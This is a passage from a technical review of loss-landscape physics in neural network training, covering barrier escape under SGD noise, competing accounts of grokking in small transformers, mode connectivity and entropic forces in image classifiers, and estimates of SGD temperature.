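However, with the three-layer penalty, learning the weaker feature lowers the total loss only if μ is below (η/2)^(4/3), or about 0.295. At μ = 0.32, the supposedly trapped network already has the lower loss, and the network that has learned both features is in the metastable state. Escaping toward the second feature would raise the loss and require crossing a barrier three times as high as the one in the opposite direction. The reported behaviour makes more sense at μ = 0.03, where learning the feature clearly lowers the loss, but the barrier there is more than a thousand times lower.

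The slope of the fitted line gives the much higher barrier of 0.15 mentioned earlier. Converting the slope to a barrier height requires the constant that links learning rate and batch size to temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner estimated this constant from the total variance of the gradient noise but do not give its value. If they used the total over all 170 weights where they needed the average per weight, the temperature and the barrier would both be 170 times too high, and the corrected barrier would be about 0.0009.

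They instead explain the gap by arguing that the landscape is broader at the saddle than at the minimum. This does not explain the slope, because curvature enters the Eyring–Kramers formula only through the prefactor, which shifts the line up or down without making it steeper. A broader saddle is also easier to find, which would make escape faster.

The height of the barrier in this experiment is therefore unknown. The evidence still supports activated escape, meaning that the network needs a fluctuation to leave its basin and takes far longer to escape when the noise is weaker. The lowest path may also understate the effective barrier because SGD noise varies with direction. If the noise is weaker than average along the escape route, a small rise in loss can hold the network as well as a much larger rise would under uniform noise.

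### Power-law escape

A straight line also does not show that the Arrhenius law is the right one. Under the power law that Mori and colleagues derived for squared-error losses, the escape time is proportional to

(loss at saddle / loss at minimum)^(B/(αh) + 1 − n/2),

where B is the batch size, α the learning rate, h the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and n the number of directions with substantial curvature. The logarithm of this time is also linear in B/α.

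An experiment to tell the two laws apart would have to change the loss at the minimum while keeping the height of the barrier fixed. Suppose the saddle is 0.1 above the minimum. For uniform noise, the exponential factor is the same whether the minimum has a loss of 0.1 or 1.0. In the power law, the ratio of the saddle's loss to the minimum's is 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so for large B/α the logarithm of the escape time is about seven times larger in the first. Ersoy and Wiesner's network would be poorly suited to this test, because even the largest barrier to learning in the table, 0.028, raises the loss by less than 9 per cent, and the two laws nearly agree for such small rises.

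Mori and colleagues tested their formula on a network with ten hidden units that classified digits as odd or even. They measured how long SGD took to push the loss above various thresholds, and the times followed a power law. The exponent matched the theory when they set n to 9, close to the rough estimate of 10 they got from the curvatures. Crossing a threshold is easier to detect than escaping a basin, but it does not show that the network would have settled somewhere else.

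Both laws assume Gaussian noise. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, a 2026 paper, notes that escape can be qualitatively different under heavy-tailed noise, where very large fluctuations are more common.

### Jumps that go only one way

Wang and Jacot (2023) pose a more serious challenge in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. For deep linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix, they proved that SGD can jump from a solution with more features to one with fewer but has zero probability of jumping back. The proof requires a sufficiently small penalty and learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps from fewer features to more. They list Wang and Jacot's paper in their references but do not discuss the conflict.

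The asymmetry arises because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layers. When a feature's weights are near zero in every layer, the gradient toward learning it and the noise in that gradient almost vanish, while the penalty keeps shrinking the weights. In a chain with weight a in each of three layers, one SGD step increases a only if the feature's strength in that batch exceeds roughly μ/a. For a = 0.01 and μ = 0.32, that threshold is 32, forty times the feature's true strength. Even at μ = 0.03 it is 3, far outside the normal variation between batches of 64. Sampling noise alone therefore seems unable to make the network start learning a fully unlearned feature.

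Noise of constant strength can push a network over a loss barrier. Ziyin and Ueda started networks near zero and added Gaussian noise at every step. In the deeper networks, the loss first rose slowly and then fell steeply, as expected when a system climbs out of a local minimum. A similar source of noise may have caused the escapes in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments, or their networks may have kept more of the missing feature than intended.

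Losing a feature is easier, because if SGD happens to draw the same few parts of the data many times in a row, the penalty shrinks the weights that fit the rest. Wang and Jacot demonstrated this on a two-by-two matrix with one missing entry, where a solution with one feature predicts the entry correctly but a solution with two does not. With a large penalty and learning rate, a three-layer network dropped to one feature after about 2,000 steps. They copied the network before and after the drop and trained the copies with a smaller penalty and learning rate. Only the copies taken after the drop predicted the missing entry correctly.

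The theorem does not guarantee that such losses happen quickly, and Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait can be extremely long. They also note that their proof relies on drawing examples independently, whereas ordinary training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. When they made the matrix problem harder, none of the five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes a related effect, in which gradient noise draws SGD toward simpler subnetworks.

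Wang and Jacot conclude that uniform noise is a misleading model of SGD, because such noise always allows jumps in both directions and favours minima with lower loss. In their setting, SGD run for long enough ends with at most one feature, even if that solution fits the data badly.

### A behaviour that only a barrier protects

With the three-layer penalty at μ = 0.32, the weaker feature is a learned behaviour that persists only because of a loss barrier. The network would have a lower loss without the feature, but the loss must first rise by 0.009 for the network to lose it. If the logarithm of such a behaviour's lifetime is linear in batch size divided by learning rate, a behaviour that lasts 1,000 epochs at one value of that ratio and 10,000 at twice that value would last 100,000 at three times that value. It could survive a long period of fine-tuning at a low learning rate and still disappear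 quickly at a higher one, so a single test at a low learning rate would be weak evidence of its durability. If Wang and Jacot's result applies, sampling noise would not bring the behaviour back once it was lost.

In this network, the change in the data needed to remove the barrier depends on the penalty μ. The learned state exists only while μ is below 3(η/4)^(4/3), where η is the feature's strength. At μ = 0.32, the state disappears if new data reduce η from 0.8 to below 0.747, a drop of about 7 per cent. At μ = 0.03, where the feature also lowers the total loss, η would have to fall below 0.13. If the new data contain the same inputs but the feature is absent from the outputs, η is zero and the learned state does not exist at any positive penalty. The network then forgets the feature even without noise, and a large batch or a small learning rate can only slow the forgetting.

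## Delayed generalisation in a small transformer: phase transition or glass

The trapped linear network's fault was visible in its training error, which stayed high until the network learned the missing feature. Grokking is harder to detect because the network fits all its training data, with a training loss of almost zero, but still gets nearly every new example wrong. Much later in training, with the same data and settings, it starts getting them right.

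The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 67, 40 + 30 gives 3, because 70 is 3 more than 67. The full table has 67 × 67 = 4,489 entries. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest, on which guessing would be right 1.5 per cent of the time. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025) reports that in the first experiments, which used a modulus of 97, the network took about 1,000 steps to memorise the training entries and about a million to generalise.

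A network can fit the training entries equally well by memorising each answer separately or by learning a general rule. For example, it can represent each number as an angle on a circle and add two numbers by rotating through both angles, which also works for entries outside the training set. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) divides training into memorisation, formation of the general circuit, and cleanup. With a modulus of 113, grokking occurred when the training set held 30 to 50 per cent of the table, and it came later with less data.

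### The first-order account

In a first-order phase transition, such as boiling, a barrier separates two distinct states of equal free energy. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that grokking is a transition of this kind. They study networks trained to equilibrium by Langevin dynamics and calculate how the equilibrium changes with the noise, the amount of data and the number of hidden units.

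In Rubin and colleagues' main model, each input is a list of 150 random numbers, and the correct output is z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), where z is a weighted sum of those numbers. This function is a straight line with a cubic correction. A network with 700 hidden units learns it from 3,000 examples. For each hidden unit, they measure the overlap Φ between its input weights and the weights that define z. Φ is near 0 for a unit that has learned nothing specific about the target, and near 1 or −1 for a unit that has specialised in it.

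At high noise, the free energy of a hidden unit has one minimum, at Φ = 0. As the noise falls, two more minima form near 1 and −1 and eventually become as deep as the first. A unit specialises when it moves to one of these new minima. Each unit that does so reduces the network's error, which weakens the force on the others. The three minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of noise levels while the share of specialised units grows, much as droplets form in a vapour. At lower noise still, all the units specialise.

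Rubin and colleagues tested this by training 200 networks at each of several sizes. The networks began to learn the cubic term at a noise variance of about 0.18. In larger networks, the change was sharper and the measured distribution of Φ was closer to the theory. An infinitely wide network, whose hidden units do not specialise, would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic term.

The theory treats the training set as a continuum, so it has no difference between training and test error. To look for delayed generalisation, Rubin and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with only 600 examples and a stronger cubic term. With 2,800 hidden units, Φ had a single minimum. With 1,400 and 700 units, new minima appeared, and in the narrowest networks the test loss fell sharply after a long delay. This is their most direct evidence, because the new minima and the delay occurred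 in the same networks, but it does not show that crossing between the minima caused the delay.

They also applied the theory to modular addition, using the whole table for training. Here Φ is the strength of one wave pattern in a hidden unit's input weights. If the pattern is equally strong for both of the numbers being added, its negative log-probability is

P(Φ − UΦ² + γΦ³/3),

where P is the modulus, γ is the strength of an extra penalty on large weights, and U rises as the noise falls. Their example has P = 401 and γ = 0.0001. By this formula, the minimum at 0 acquires a rival of equal depth at Φ ≈ 173 when U ≈ 0.0115. The barrier between them, at Φ ≈ 58, is about 10,000 high, so weights there are less probable by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Noise would never carry a unit across in practice. The formula gives the most probable weights at equilibrium, but crossing this barrier cannot be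 how a real network reaches them.

### The glass account

A liquid becomes a glass when it cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. The glass then moves slowly toward equilibrium. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that memorisation resembles the rapid cooling and that grokking resembles the slow move toward equilibrium.

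The experiments used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind chatbots, and three tasks in arithmetic modulo 67. Half of each task's table served as training data. The optimiser was AdamW, a standard choice that adapts the step size for each weight and steadily shrinks the weights. The network learned x + y after a delay and x² + y after a longer one, but it never learned x³ + xy² + y.

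Zhang and colleagues looked for a barrier between memorisation and generalisation by measuring the entropy S of the weight settings at every combination of training loss and test accuracy. If few settings lay between the two, S would dip between low and high test accuracy.

Drawing weights at random would not work, because nearly all weight settings have a high loss. Wang–Landau molecular dynamics solves this by driving the network away from places it has already visited:

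1. Divide the plane of log training loss and test accuracy into small cells, and set the estimated entropy of each cell to zero.
2. Give every weight a random velocity, as if it were a particle.
3. Find the cell that matches the network's current loss and accuracy, and accelerate the weights in the direction that lowers the estimated entropy.
4. Apply some friction and small random kicks, which together keep the average speed steady.
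5. Move the weights and add a small amount to the estimated entropy around the current cell.
6. Repeat from step 3. The amounts added in step 5 grow at first and then shrink in inverse proportion to time, so that the estimate settles.

Without the correction, the network would visit each cell in proportion to its volume, e^S, but the estimate Ŝ changes this to e^(S − Ŝ). Suppose one cell has about 22,000 times the volume of its neighbour, an entropy difference of 10. The network visits the larger cell more often at first, which raises the estimate there. Once the two estimates differ by 10, it visits both cells equally often. When visits are even across the whole plane, Ŝ matches S apart from a constant.

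Zhang and colleagues replaced test accuracy with a smooth approximation, because accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They also kept each layer's weights within fixed limits, because the volume would otherwise be infinite, and added a term to keep the network from spending unnecessary time at high losses. The three maps took between 20 and 80 million epochs, at about 100 GPU-hours per million. They stopped each run when its map no longer changed much, which is a weak check, as Yallup's missed spike shows.

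### What the entropy map showed

For the two tasks the network learned, training followed an L-shaped path across the map. The loss fell while test accuracy stayed low, and then accuracy rose at low loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along the second part of the path and no rise in training loss, and concluded that the network had no free-energy barrier to cross.

They then marked the test accuracy with the highest entropy at each training loss. At low loss, this equilibrium curve was far above AdamW's path, so generalising settings filled much more of the available volume than memorising ones. The curve was also continuous, which they took as further evidence against a first-order transition. For the task that the network never learned, the highest-entropy settings did not generalise either.

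A control experiment rescaled the weights after every step to keep their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 30, a method known to prevent grokking. The training path then ran just below the equilibrium curve, as the glass account predicts for slow cooling.

They also built an optimiser, WanD, from a one-dimensional version of the sampler. It uses only the training loss and pushes the network away from loss levels where it has already spent time. On x + y, WanD and AdamW both generalised after about 2,000 steps, but with WanD there was almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalising. WanD must therefore have removed the delay mainly by fitting the training data more slowly.

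With WanD, the overall size of the weights grew to about 175, which is a clear counterexample to the theory that a network generalises only once its weights have shrunk into a suitable range. WanD is less convincing as a training method, because Zhang and colleagues report that it is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation. A later version, which blends WanD with AdamW, was nearly three times as fast as AdamW on x² + y, but it used test accuracy to set the blend, so the comparison was unfair.

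### Do the two accounts conflict?

Zhang and colleagues write that their results overturn the first-order account, but also suggest that the disagreement may come from differences in the networks and data.

| | Rubin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer | One-layer transformer |
| Data | Random inputs, or the whole addition table | Half of the table |
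| Training | Langevin dynamics | AdamW |
| Coordinate | Overlap of one hidden unit with the target | Test accuracy of the whole network |
| What changes | Noise, data or width | Training loss |

The choice of coordinate matters most, because Zhang and colleagues expect a first-order transition to make test accuracy jump, whereas in the theory of Rubin and colleagues only individual hidden units jump. The network's error falls gradually as more units do so. In their modular-addition example, it falls by 30 per cent as the noise variance drops from 0.227 to 0.175. A continuous curve for the whole network is therefore compatible with their theory.

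A map with two axes can also hide a barrier. Suppose one region of weight space contains settings with test accuracies from 0 to 60 per cent, another contains settings from 40 to 100 per cent, and no low-loss path joins them. The map would show no gap, because it adds up all the settings with the same loss and accuracy. A different coordinate, such as the strength of the circular number pattern, might reveal the barrier. The map rules out a scarcity of settings at intermediate accuracies, but it does not show that a low-loss path connects them.

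Treating the map as AdamW's equilibrium is also problematic because the map counts all settings within the limits equally, whereas AdamW's weight decay favours small weights. The equilibrium curve shows where volume is greatest inside those limits, which may not be where AdamW would eventually settle.

Even a perfect map of the loss landscape would not show how fast a network trains. A network can take a long time to cross a wide region if the slope is gentle. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the tiny gradients that remain once the training loss is very low.

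Kozyrev offers another explanation, in which the network wanders at random among zero-loss solutions until it passes an entropic barrier into a wide valley. Distance grows in proportion to the number of steps when motion is steady, but only to the square root of that number when it is random. If memorisation takes 1,000 steps, wandering equally far would take 1,000², or a million, steps, which matches the first experiments. But the match depends on assuming that the distances and step sizes are the same in both stages. In this account, more data shortens the delay because each extra example rules out a share of the memorising solutions but leaves the general rule intact. This part is more plausible, though Kozyrev did no new experiments to test it.

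### Experiments during the delay

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (August 2026), Chan, Zhang and colleagues from the same group studied how the weights move during the delay. They trained the transformer on x² + y modulo 67, using all the training data at every step and no dropout, so two copies that start with the same weights follow exactly the same path. The network still grokked, so neither random wandering nor a chance fluctuation over a barrier can have caused the delay in these runs.

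The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell a hundredfold within the first 100 epochs, then kept falling. Chan and colleagues also copied the network at various points in training and added a tiny amount of noise to each copy. Copies made at the start drifted apart in two stages, while copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed close together for a long time. The quenched p-spin glass ages in a similar way. During memorisation, the weights moved along a nearly straight path.

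These results fit the glass account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the network is descending a long, gentle slope in the loss. On such a slope, a network would move slowly and in a straight line, and two copies started close together would stay close. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the network is moving slowly, but weaker evidence that the landscape is glassy.

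Chan and colleagues then tried to shorten the delay by swapping random pairs of weights within a layer whenever the path became too straight. They moved about 2 per cent of the layer's weights at a time and undid any swap that raised the loss above its starting value. The network generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Adding large random noise to the weights also made the network generalise sooner. This result does not favour any one of the three explanations, since extra noise would help a network cross a barrier, wander through a narrow passage or relax from a glassy state.

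### Comparing many sizes and many runs

Physicists distinguish a true transition from a merely steep change by studying systems of increasing size. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), with the modulus as the system size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. They trained 50 networks for each combination of modulus and share, and measured how strongly the variation in each network's hidden activity was concentrated in its five strongest patterns. They consider this a better measure of internal reorganisation than test accuracy.

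The change became sharper as the modulus grew. A statistic based on the spread between runs gave curves that crossed at nearly the same training share for every modulus, about 0.39 in the first set of experiments and 0.42 in a finer one. The largest variation between runs also kept growing with the modulus, as expected at a true transition, whereas in a smooth crossover it would level off. A model with continued growth fitted much better than one that levelled off, although Bi and colleagues tried only one simple formula for levelling off.

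The results do not settle the type of transition. At the two largest moduli, the same statistic became negative, which can indicate a first-order transition. But such a transition should also divide the runs near the crossing into two distinct groups, and the results showed only one. The results support a sharp boundary in the amount of data, but they do not explain the delay at a fixed amount of data, which is the main subject of the glass account.

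Individual runs are a poor basis for deciding between these accounts. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10, then repeated each run with a different number of processor threads. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 pairs of runs with the same random seed, one run generalised and the other failed. The overall success rate barely changed, at 74 and 81 out of 300. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed 19 of 100 outcomes, again with almost no effect on the total.

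If rounding errors had redrawn each outcome at random, about 115 of the 300 pairs and 25 of the 100 would have differed. The seed therefore still had a large influence in the first comparison, but much less in the second. Ootani had earlier seen an apparently large effect of thread count, with success falling from 95 to 55 per cent, but it disappeared in the paired runs. This small model generalised soon after it memorised, so the experiment mostly measures whether a network generalises at all and provides less information about how long the delay lasts.

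### A replica test that gave no verdict

Training many networks also lets researchers compare their weights. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, September 2026) reports on 64 networks trained on addition modulo 113. In a preregistered test, Opus and Lu asked whether the distribution of overlaps between pairs of networks, which reveals separate states in a spin glass, changes when the networks grok.

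Two networks may have their hidden units in different orders, so a program has to match the units before the weights can be compared. The matching program reordered the weights but left the biases, the constants added to each unit's input, in their old positions. The reordered network therefore computed a different function from the original, and none of the weight overlaps could be trusted.

Opus and Lu had checked the program by scrambling a network and then restoring it, which gave a perfect overlap of 1. But the same faulty routine did both, so the error cancelled out. Comparing the network's outputs before and after reordering would have exposed the fault.

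The registered rules also required calculations at two levels of numerical precision to agree within one part in a million. All 120 pairs failed. With 227,313 weights, ordinary rounding error is about 57 times larger than this limit, so failure was almost certain. The registered outcome was "undetermined".

Opus and Lu later found that their main statistic had no power to detect changes of the size they simulated. The spread of the overlaps grew by a factor of 5.6, but the faulty matching affects this result too. They also did not run a planned comparison with a control group trained on random labels, which would have shown whether continued training alone widens the spread. A valid test would need that control group, a matching step that leaves every output unchanged, and a power calculation done before the data are collected. It would also have to allow for other weight changes that leave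 the function intact, such as doubling a unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights.

### Recognising a memorised solution

One measurement by Opus and Lu did not depend on the faulty matching. They compared the predictions of the 16 networks trained on 40 per cent of the table. After memorisation, pairs of networks gave the same answer to only 2.3 per cent of the unseen sums. After grokking, they agreed on all of them, which follows directly from perfect test accuracy. The low agreement after memorisation suggests that disagreement on new inputs can reveal memorisation even when nobody knows the correct answers, because networks that have memorised the same data answer those inputs differently. Agreement is less informative, because several networks can learn the same wrong rule.

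Neither the training loss nor an entropy measured from it alone can distinguish memorised solutions from generalising ones. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two only because their map included test accuracy as an axis. Persistence is not a reliable sign either, because in the runs by Chan and colleagues the network kept its memorised solution for thousands of epochs, even though the earlier map had shown that generalising solutions fill far more of the volume at low loss.

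These networks all kept training on the same data, so their eventual move to the general rule does not show which solution would better withstand fine-tuning. A researcher could test this by saving a network before and after it groks, training both copies on a table with some answers changed, and counting how many of the original training answers each copy still gives.

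## Image classifiers: low-loss paths that training does not follow

Researchers can train two image classifiers from different random weights and then find a continuous path between them along which the training loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity. Yet a network that keeps training at one end of the path stays near that end. If no high loss barrier keeps it there, something else must, and it may respond to fine-tuning differently than a barrier would.

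### Finding a path between two networks

The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, partly because their hidden units are in different orders. Huang and Deng describe work in which reordering one network's units to match the other's removed nearly all of the barrier. Without this reordering, a low-loss path between the networks has to curve.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path whose highest point is as low as possible. They used the nudged elastic band, a method that chemists developed to trace how molecules change shape:

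1. Place a chain of network copies, called pivots, along the straight line between the two trained networks, and keep the two end copies fixed.
2. At each of the other pivots, find the downhill direction of the loss and remove the part that points along the chain.
3. Move each pivot a small step in the direction that remains.
4. Space the pivots evenly again and return to step 2.
5. From time to time, check the loss between neighbouring pivots, and insert a new pivot wherever the loss is much higher than the two neighbours suggest.

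Without step 2, the pivots would slide down toward the ends and leave the highest part of the path unmeasured. The method gives an upper limit on the barrier, because a better search might find a lower path.

Draxler and colleagues applied this to 14 types of network, with ten networks of each type, using CIFAR-100 and the similar CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes. Half of the types were ResNets and DenseNets, deep image classifiers with connections that skip over layers. The rest were simpler networks without these connections.

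| Network and data | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

These barriers are low compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, but that comparison does not determine how long escape takes. Under uniform noise at a temperature of 0.001, a rise of 0.0162 would multiply the escape time by about 11 million. Under the power law that Mori and colleagues derived for squared-error losses, escape time depends on the ratio of the losses, which is 2 for the first network and nearly 6 for the second. The 2018 result rules out high barriers, but it does not show that training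 noise could carry a network along the path.

Draxler and colleagues attribute the low barriers to spare capacity. Suppose a small network solves XOR with two hidden units whose roles are to be swapped. With only those two units, the network must misclassify an example during the swap. If there is a third, spare unit, it can first take over one unit's role. The replaced unit can then change without affecting the output until it is ready for its new role. Large networks have many units that could serve as spares.

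### Slow training without barriers

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) compared the training of image classifiers with how the p-spin glass evolves after a quench. They trained four kinds of network with SGD at a constant learning rate and measured how far the weights moved between a waiting time and various later times.

Training had three stages. The loss first stayed roughly constant, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. During this fall the networks aged like a glass, and the longer training had run, the longer the weights took to move a given distance. When the loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped and the weights diffused at a rate that depended mainly on the strength of the gradient noise.

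The p-spin glass differs from the classifiers in the last stage, because it keeps ageing and its energy stays well above the minimum. The classifiers reached the bottom of the loss within a practical training time, which would be very unlikely if they had to cross large barriers. One of the four networks also aged even though it closely resembled a model that provably has no barriers when it is wide enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues therefore attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. When they cut that network to ten hidden units, it could no longer fit the data, and its weights showed the temporary trapping typical of a glass.

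If the weights of a large network keep diffusing along the bottom of the loss landscape at almost constant loss, one might expect them to drift along the connecting paths. This makes it more puzzling that training does not follow those paths.

### The force toward flatter regions

One possible explanation is the entropic force, as in the narrowing valley of the first section, with loss ½g(y)x². At a sideways distance x, the force along the floor is −½g′(y)x², where g′ is the rate at which the curvature g changes with the position y. This force is zero exactly on the floor, but noise keeps pushing the weights to either side. If the sideways motion is fast, x² averages T/g(y) before y has changed much. The average force is then

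−½g′(y) × T/g(y) = −d/dy [(T/2) ln g(y)].

The expression in brackets is the extra energy given earlier. The volume of the valley gives the same result, since the valley's effective width is proportional to 1/√g, and −T times the logarithm of that width is (T/2) ln g plus a constant.

Costs add up when several sideways directions steepen together. If the curvature becomes four times higher in k directions, the cost is

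(T/2) k ln 4, or about 0.69kT.

Steepening one direction by this amount only halves the probability of being in the steeper region, but steepening ten directions divides it by 1,024. Entropic barriers therefore depend on many directions steepening at once. For ten directions, the formula that Di Carlo and colleagues print, T ln g, would give a factor of about a million instead of 1,024.

Whether the penalty for steepness outweighs a difference in loss depends on the temperature. With a hundred directions, the penalty is about 0.069 at T = 0.001, enough to outweigh a loss that is 0.02 lower in the steep region. At T = 0.0001 the penalty is only 0.0069, which is too small to outweigh the same difference in loss.

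Huang and Deng note that the noise in SGD is usually stronger in steeper directions, which changes the formula. If the sideways noise is proportional to the curvature g(y), the average of x² stays at some constant c instead of shrinking as the valley steepens. The extra energy is then ½cg(y), which grows in proportion to the curvature rather than to its logarithm. In a network that fits every training example, however, the noise fades as the loss approaches zero, and so does the entropic force.

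### Putting networks on the path

Di Carlo and colleagues tested this explanation on Wide ResNet-16-4, a ResNet with 16 layers, each four times the standard width. They trained several copies on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and connected them with the path-finding method above. Along each path, they estimated the largest curvature in any direction and the sum of the curvatures over all directions. For one path, they also estimated the curvature in each of many directions.

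The loss was often lower along the paths than at their ends, but the curvature rose sharply. A substantial entropic barrier requires more than the largest curvature to increase, and all the curvatures that were estimated separately did.

Networks often become sharper as their loss falls, so the lower loss alone might explain the higher curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the loss fell only between the first and second pivots, while the curvature kept rising further into the path. A more serious limitation is that the path search lowers the loss without regard to curvature, so it may miss a longer but flatter route. They acknowledge this bias, but they found a similar rise in curvature between related networks along straight lines, which require no path search.

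They then started networks partway along a path and trained them with a modified SGD. After every 15 ordinary steps, the algorithm moved the weights to the nearest point on the path. Moving them back after every step would have removed the sideways wandering that produces an entropic force.

The networks drifted back to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from it took longer. The loss rose on the way, so the force from the noise was stronger than the slope of the loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the return faster. The learning-rate effect held when time was measured as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so larger steps alone do not explain it. Adam and SGD with momentum produced a stronger drift than plain SGD.

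The effect of batch size is the best evidence that noise causes the drift. A high learning rate can drive weights out of sharp regions even without noise, because gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. These runs used a learning rate of 0.02, so that limit is 100.

The simple valley model predicts the direction of the drift better than its speed. In the model, the force is proportional to temperature, so the time to return should grow roughly in proportion to the batch size. In the experiments, it grew approximately exponentially. Exponential growth is more typical of a climb over a loss barrier, and these networks did have to climb.

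Another limitation is that the experiment kept the networks on the path. Without that constraint, ordinary SGD moved off it in other directions. The experiment therefore shows which way the noise pushes along this path, but not that an unconstrained network would return to the minimum where the path began.

### Networks that share their early training

Di Carlo and colleagues also studied when the barriers form. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen epoch, made copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different order. They then measured the loss and the largest curvature along the straight line between the finished copies.

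When the copies separated early, the loss rose steeply between them. This rise shrank quickly with later separation, and the copies soon lay in the same low-loss region, but the curvature between them still rose. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 with both a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-110. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that loss barriers mainly determine which region a network enters early in training, and that entropic forces have more influence on where it settles within that region.

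The order of events is convincing, but the comparison does not measure the strength of the two barriers. It uses the ratio of the highest to the lowest value along the line, for the loss and for the curvature. Doubling the largest curvature affects only one direction and raises the free energy by about 0.35T, which is too little to confine anything. Calculating the entropic barrier would require the temperature and the change in all the curvatures.

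### Measuring the temperature of SGD

The usual estimate of temperature is the ratio of learning rate to batch size. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) maps training outcomes for a network with two hidden layers. One axis of the map is this ratio, and the other is based on the size of the initial weights. The network learned well in one region, hardly learned when the initial weights were too large, and fluctuated too much to learn when the ratio was too high. The map is a useful guide to training settings, but treating the ratio as a temperature is an assumption.

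Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to measure the temperature instead. They trained two versions of a four-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, one with 8 channels and one with 64, at 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1 and a batch size of 128. The networks' outputs depended only on the direction of the weight vector. They fixed the vector's length at 1 because it could otherwise drift during training and change the effect of a given learning rate.

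To estimate the entropy, they took 1,000 sets of weights from one stretch of a training run and linked each set to its 50 nearest neighbours. The total length of the links is larger when the weights are more spread out. If D is the number of weights, N the number of sets and ℓ the total length, the estimate is

S = D ln ℓ − (D − 1) ln N,

apart from an unknown constant. The constant does not matter, because the temperature depends only on changes:

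T = dU/dS.

For example, if a slightly higher learning rate raises the average loss by 0.01 and the entropy by 1,000, the temperature is 0.00001.

In the small network, which could not fit all the training images, the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. This held for learning rates from about 0.0002 to 0.01, where the loss had settled and the network was still learning. The large network behaved similarly between 0.001 and about 0.005. At lower learning rates, its loss and entropy kept falling together during training, and the estimated temperature fell toward zero.

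The difference comes from the gradients of individual examples. Near the small network's best weights, these gradients still point in different directions and cancel only on average, so each batch shifts the weights randomly. A network that fits every example exactly has no such noise.

The large network may not have reached this ideal. If a network can fit every training example, the typical gradient for a single example should shrink in proportion to the gradient over the whole training set. In the large network it shrank more slowly, as the 0.78 power of the whole-set gradient, though the exponent approached 1 with smaller training sets. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not rule out that the temperature would settle at a small positive value with far longer training.

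Part of the agreement with thermodynamics is built in, because the researchers chose T for each learning rate so that the free energy would be lowest at that rate. The data could still have contradicted the theory if no such T existed or if T fell as the learning rate rose. But the method compares each run only with runs at other learning rates, so it does not show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution. The batch size was also constant, so the experiments test only the learning rate in the usual ratio of learning rate to batch size. The results support the existence of a measurable noise level that can fall to zero in a large network well before the learning rate does.

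### Exploring the bottom with uniform noise

Langevin dynamics avoids these doubts because the researcher sets the temperature. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2024) used it on networks with six hidden layers that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The researchers trained the networks with SGD, then switched to Langevin dynamics and measured how long a tenth of the weights took to move more than a small distance.

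In networks large enough to fit all the data, this time was proportional to 1/T at every positive temperature, as for particles that diffuse freely. These networks did not age and showed no sign of temporary trapping. At zero temperature they barely moved. When smaller networks and networks with a penalty on large weights were cold, their motion no longer depended on temperature and slowed with age, but they too lacked the trapping and diverging relaxation times of a true glass.

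Free diffusion in the large networks is not clear evidence against entropic confinement, because Kerr Winter and Janssen used a loss that is exactly zero once every example has a sufficient margin. The zero-loss region has no curvature, so no entropic force acts on the weights until they reach its edge. The classifiers in the path experiments, by contrast, used the cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero.

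Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, studied the cross-entropy loss of a network with 900 weights that had memorised 300 random examples. When they added uniform noise, the average loss rose in proportion to the temperature T, as it does in a bowl of fixed curvature. Each curved direction adds T/2 to the average loss, so they could count the directions that constrained the weights, and they found only 20 to 60.

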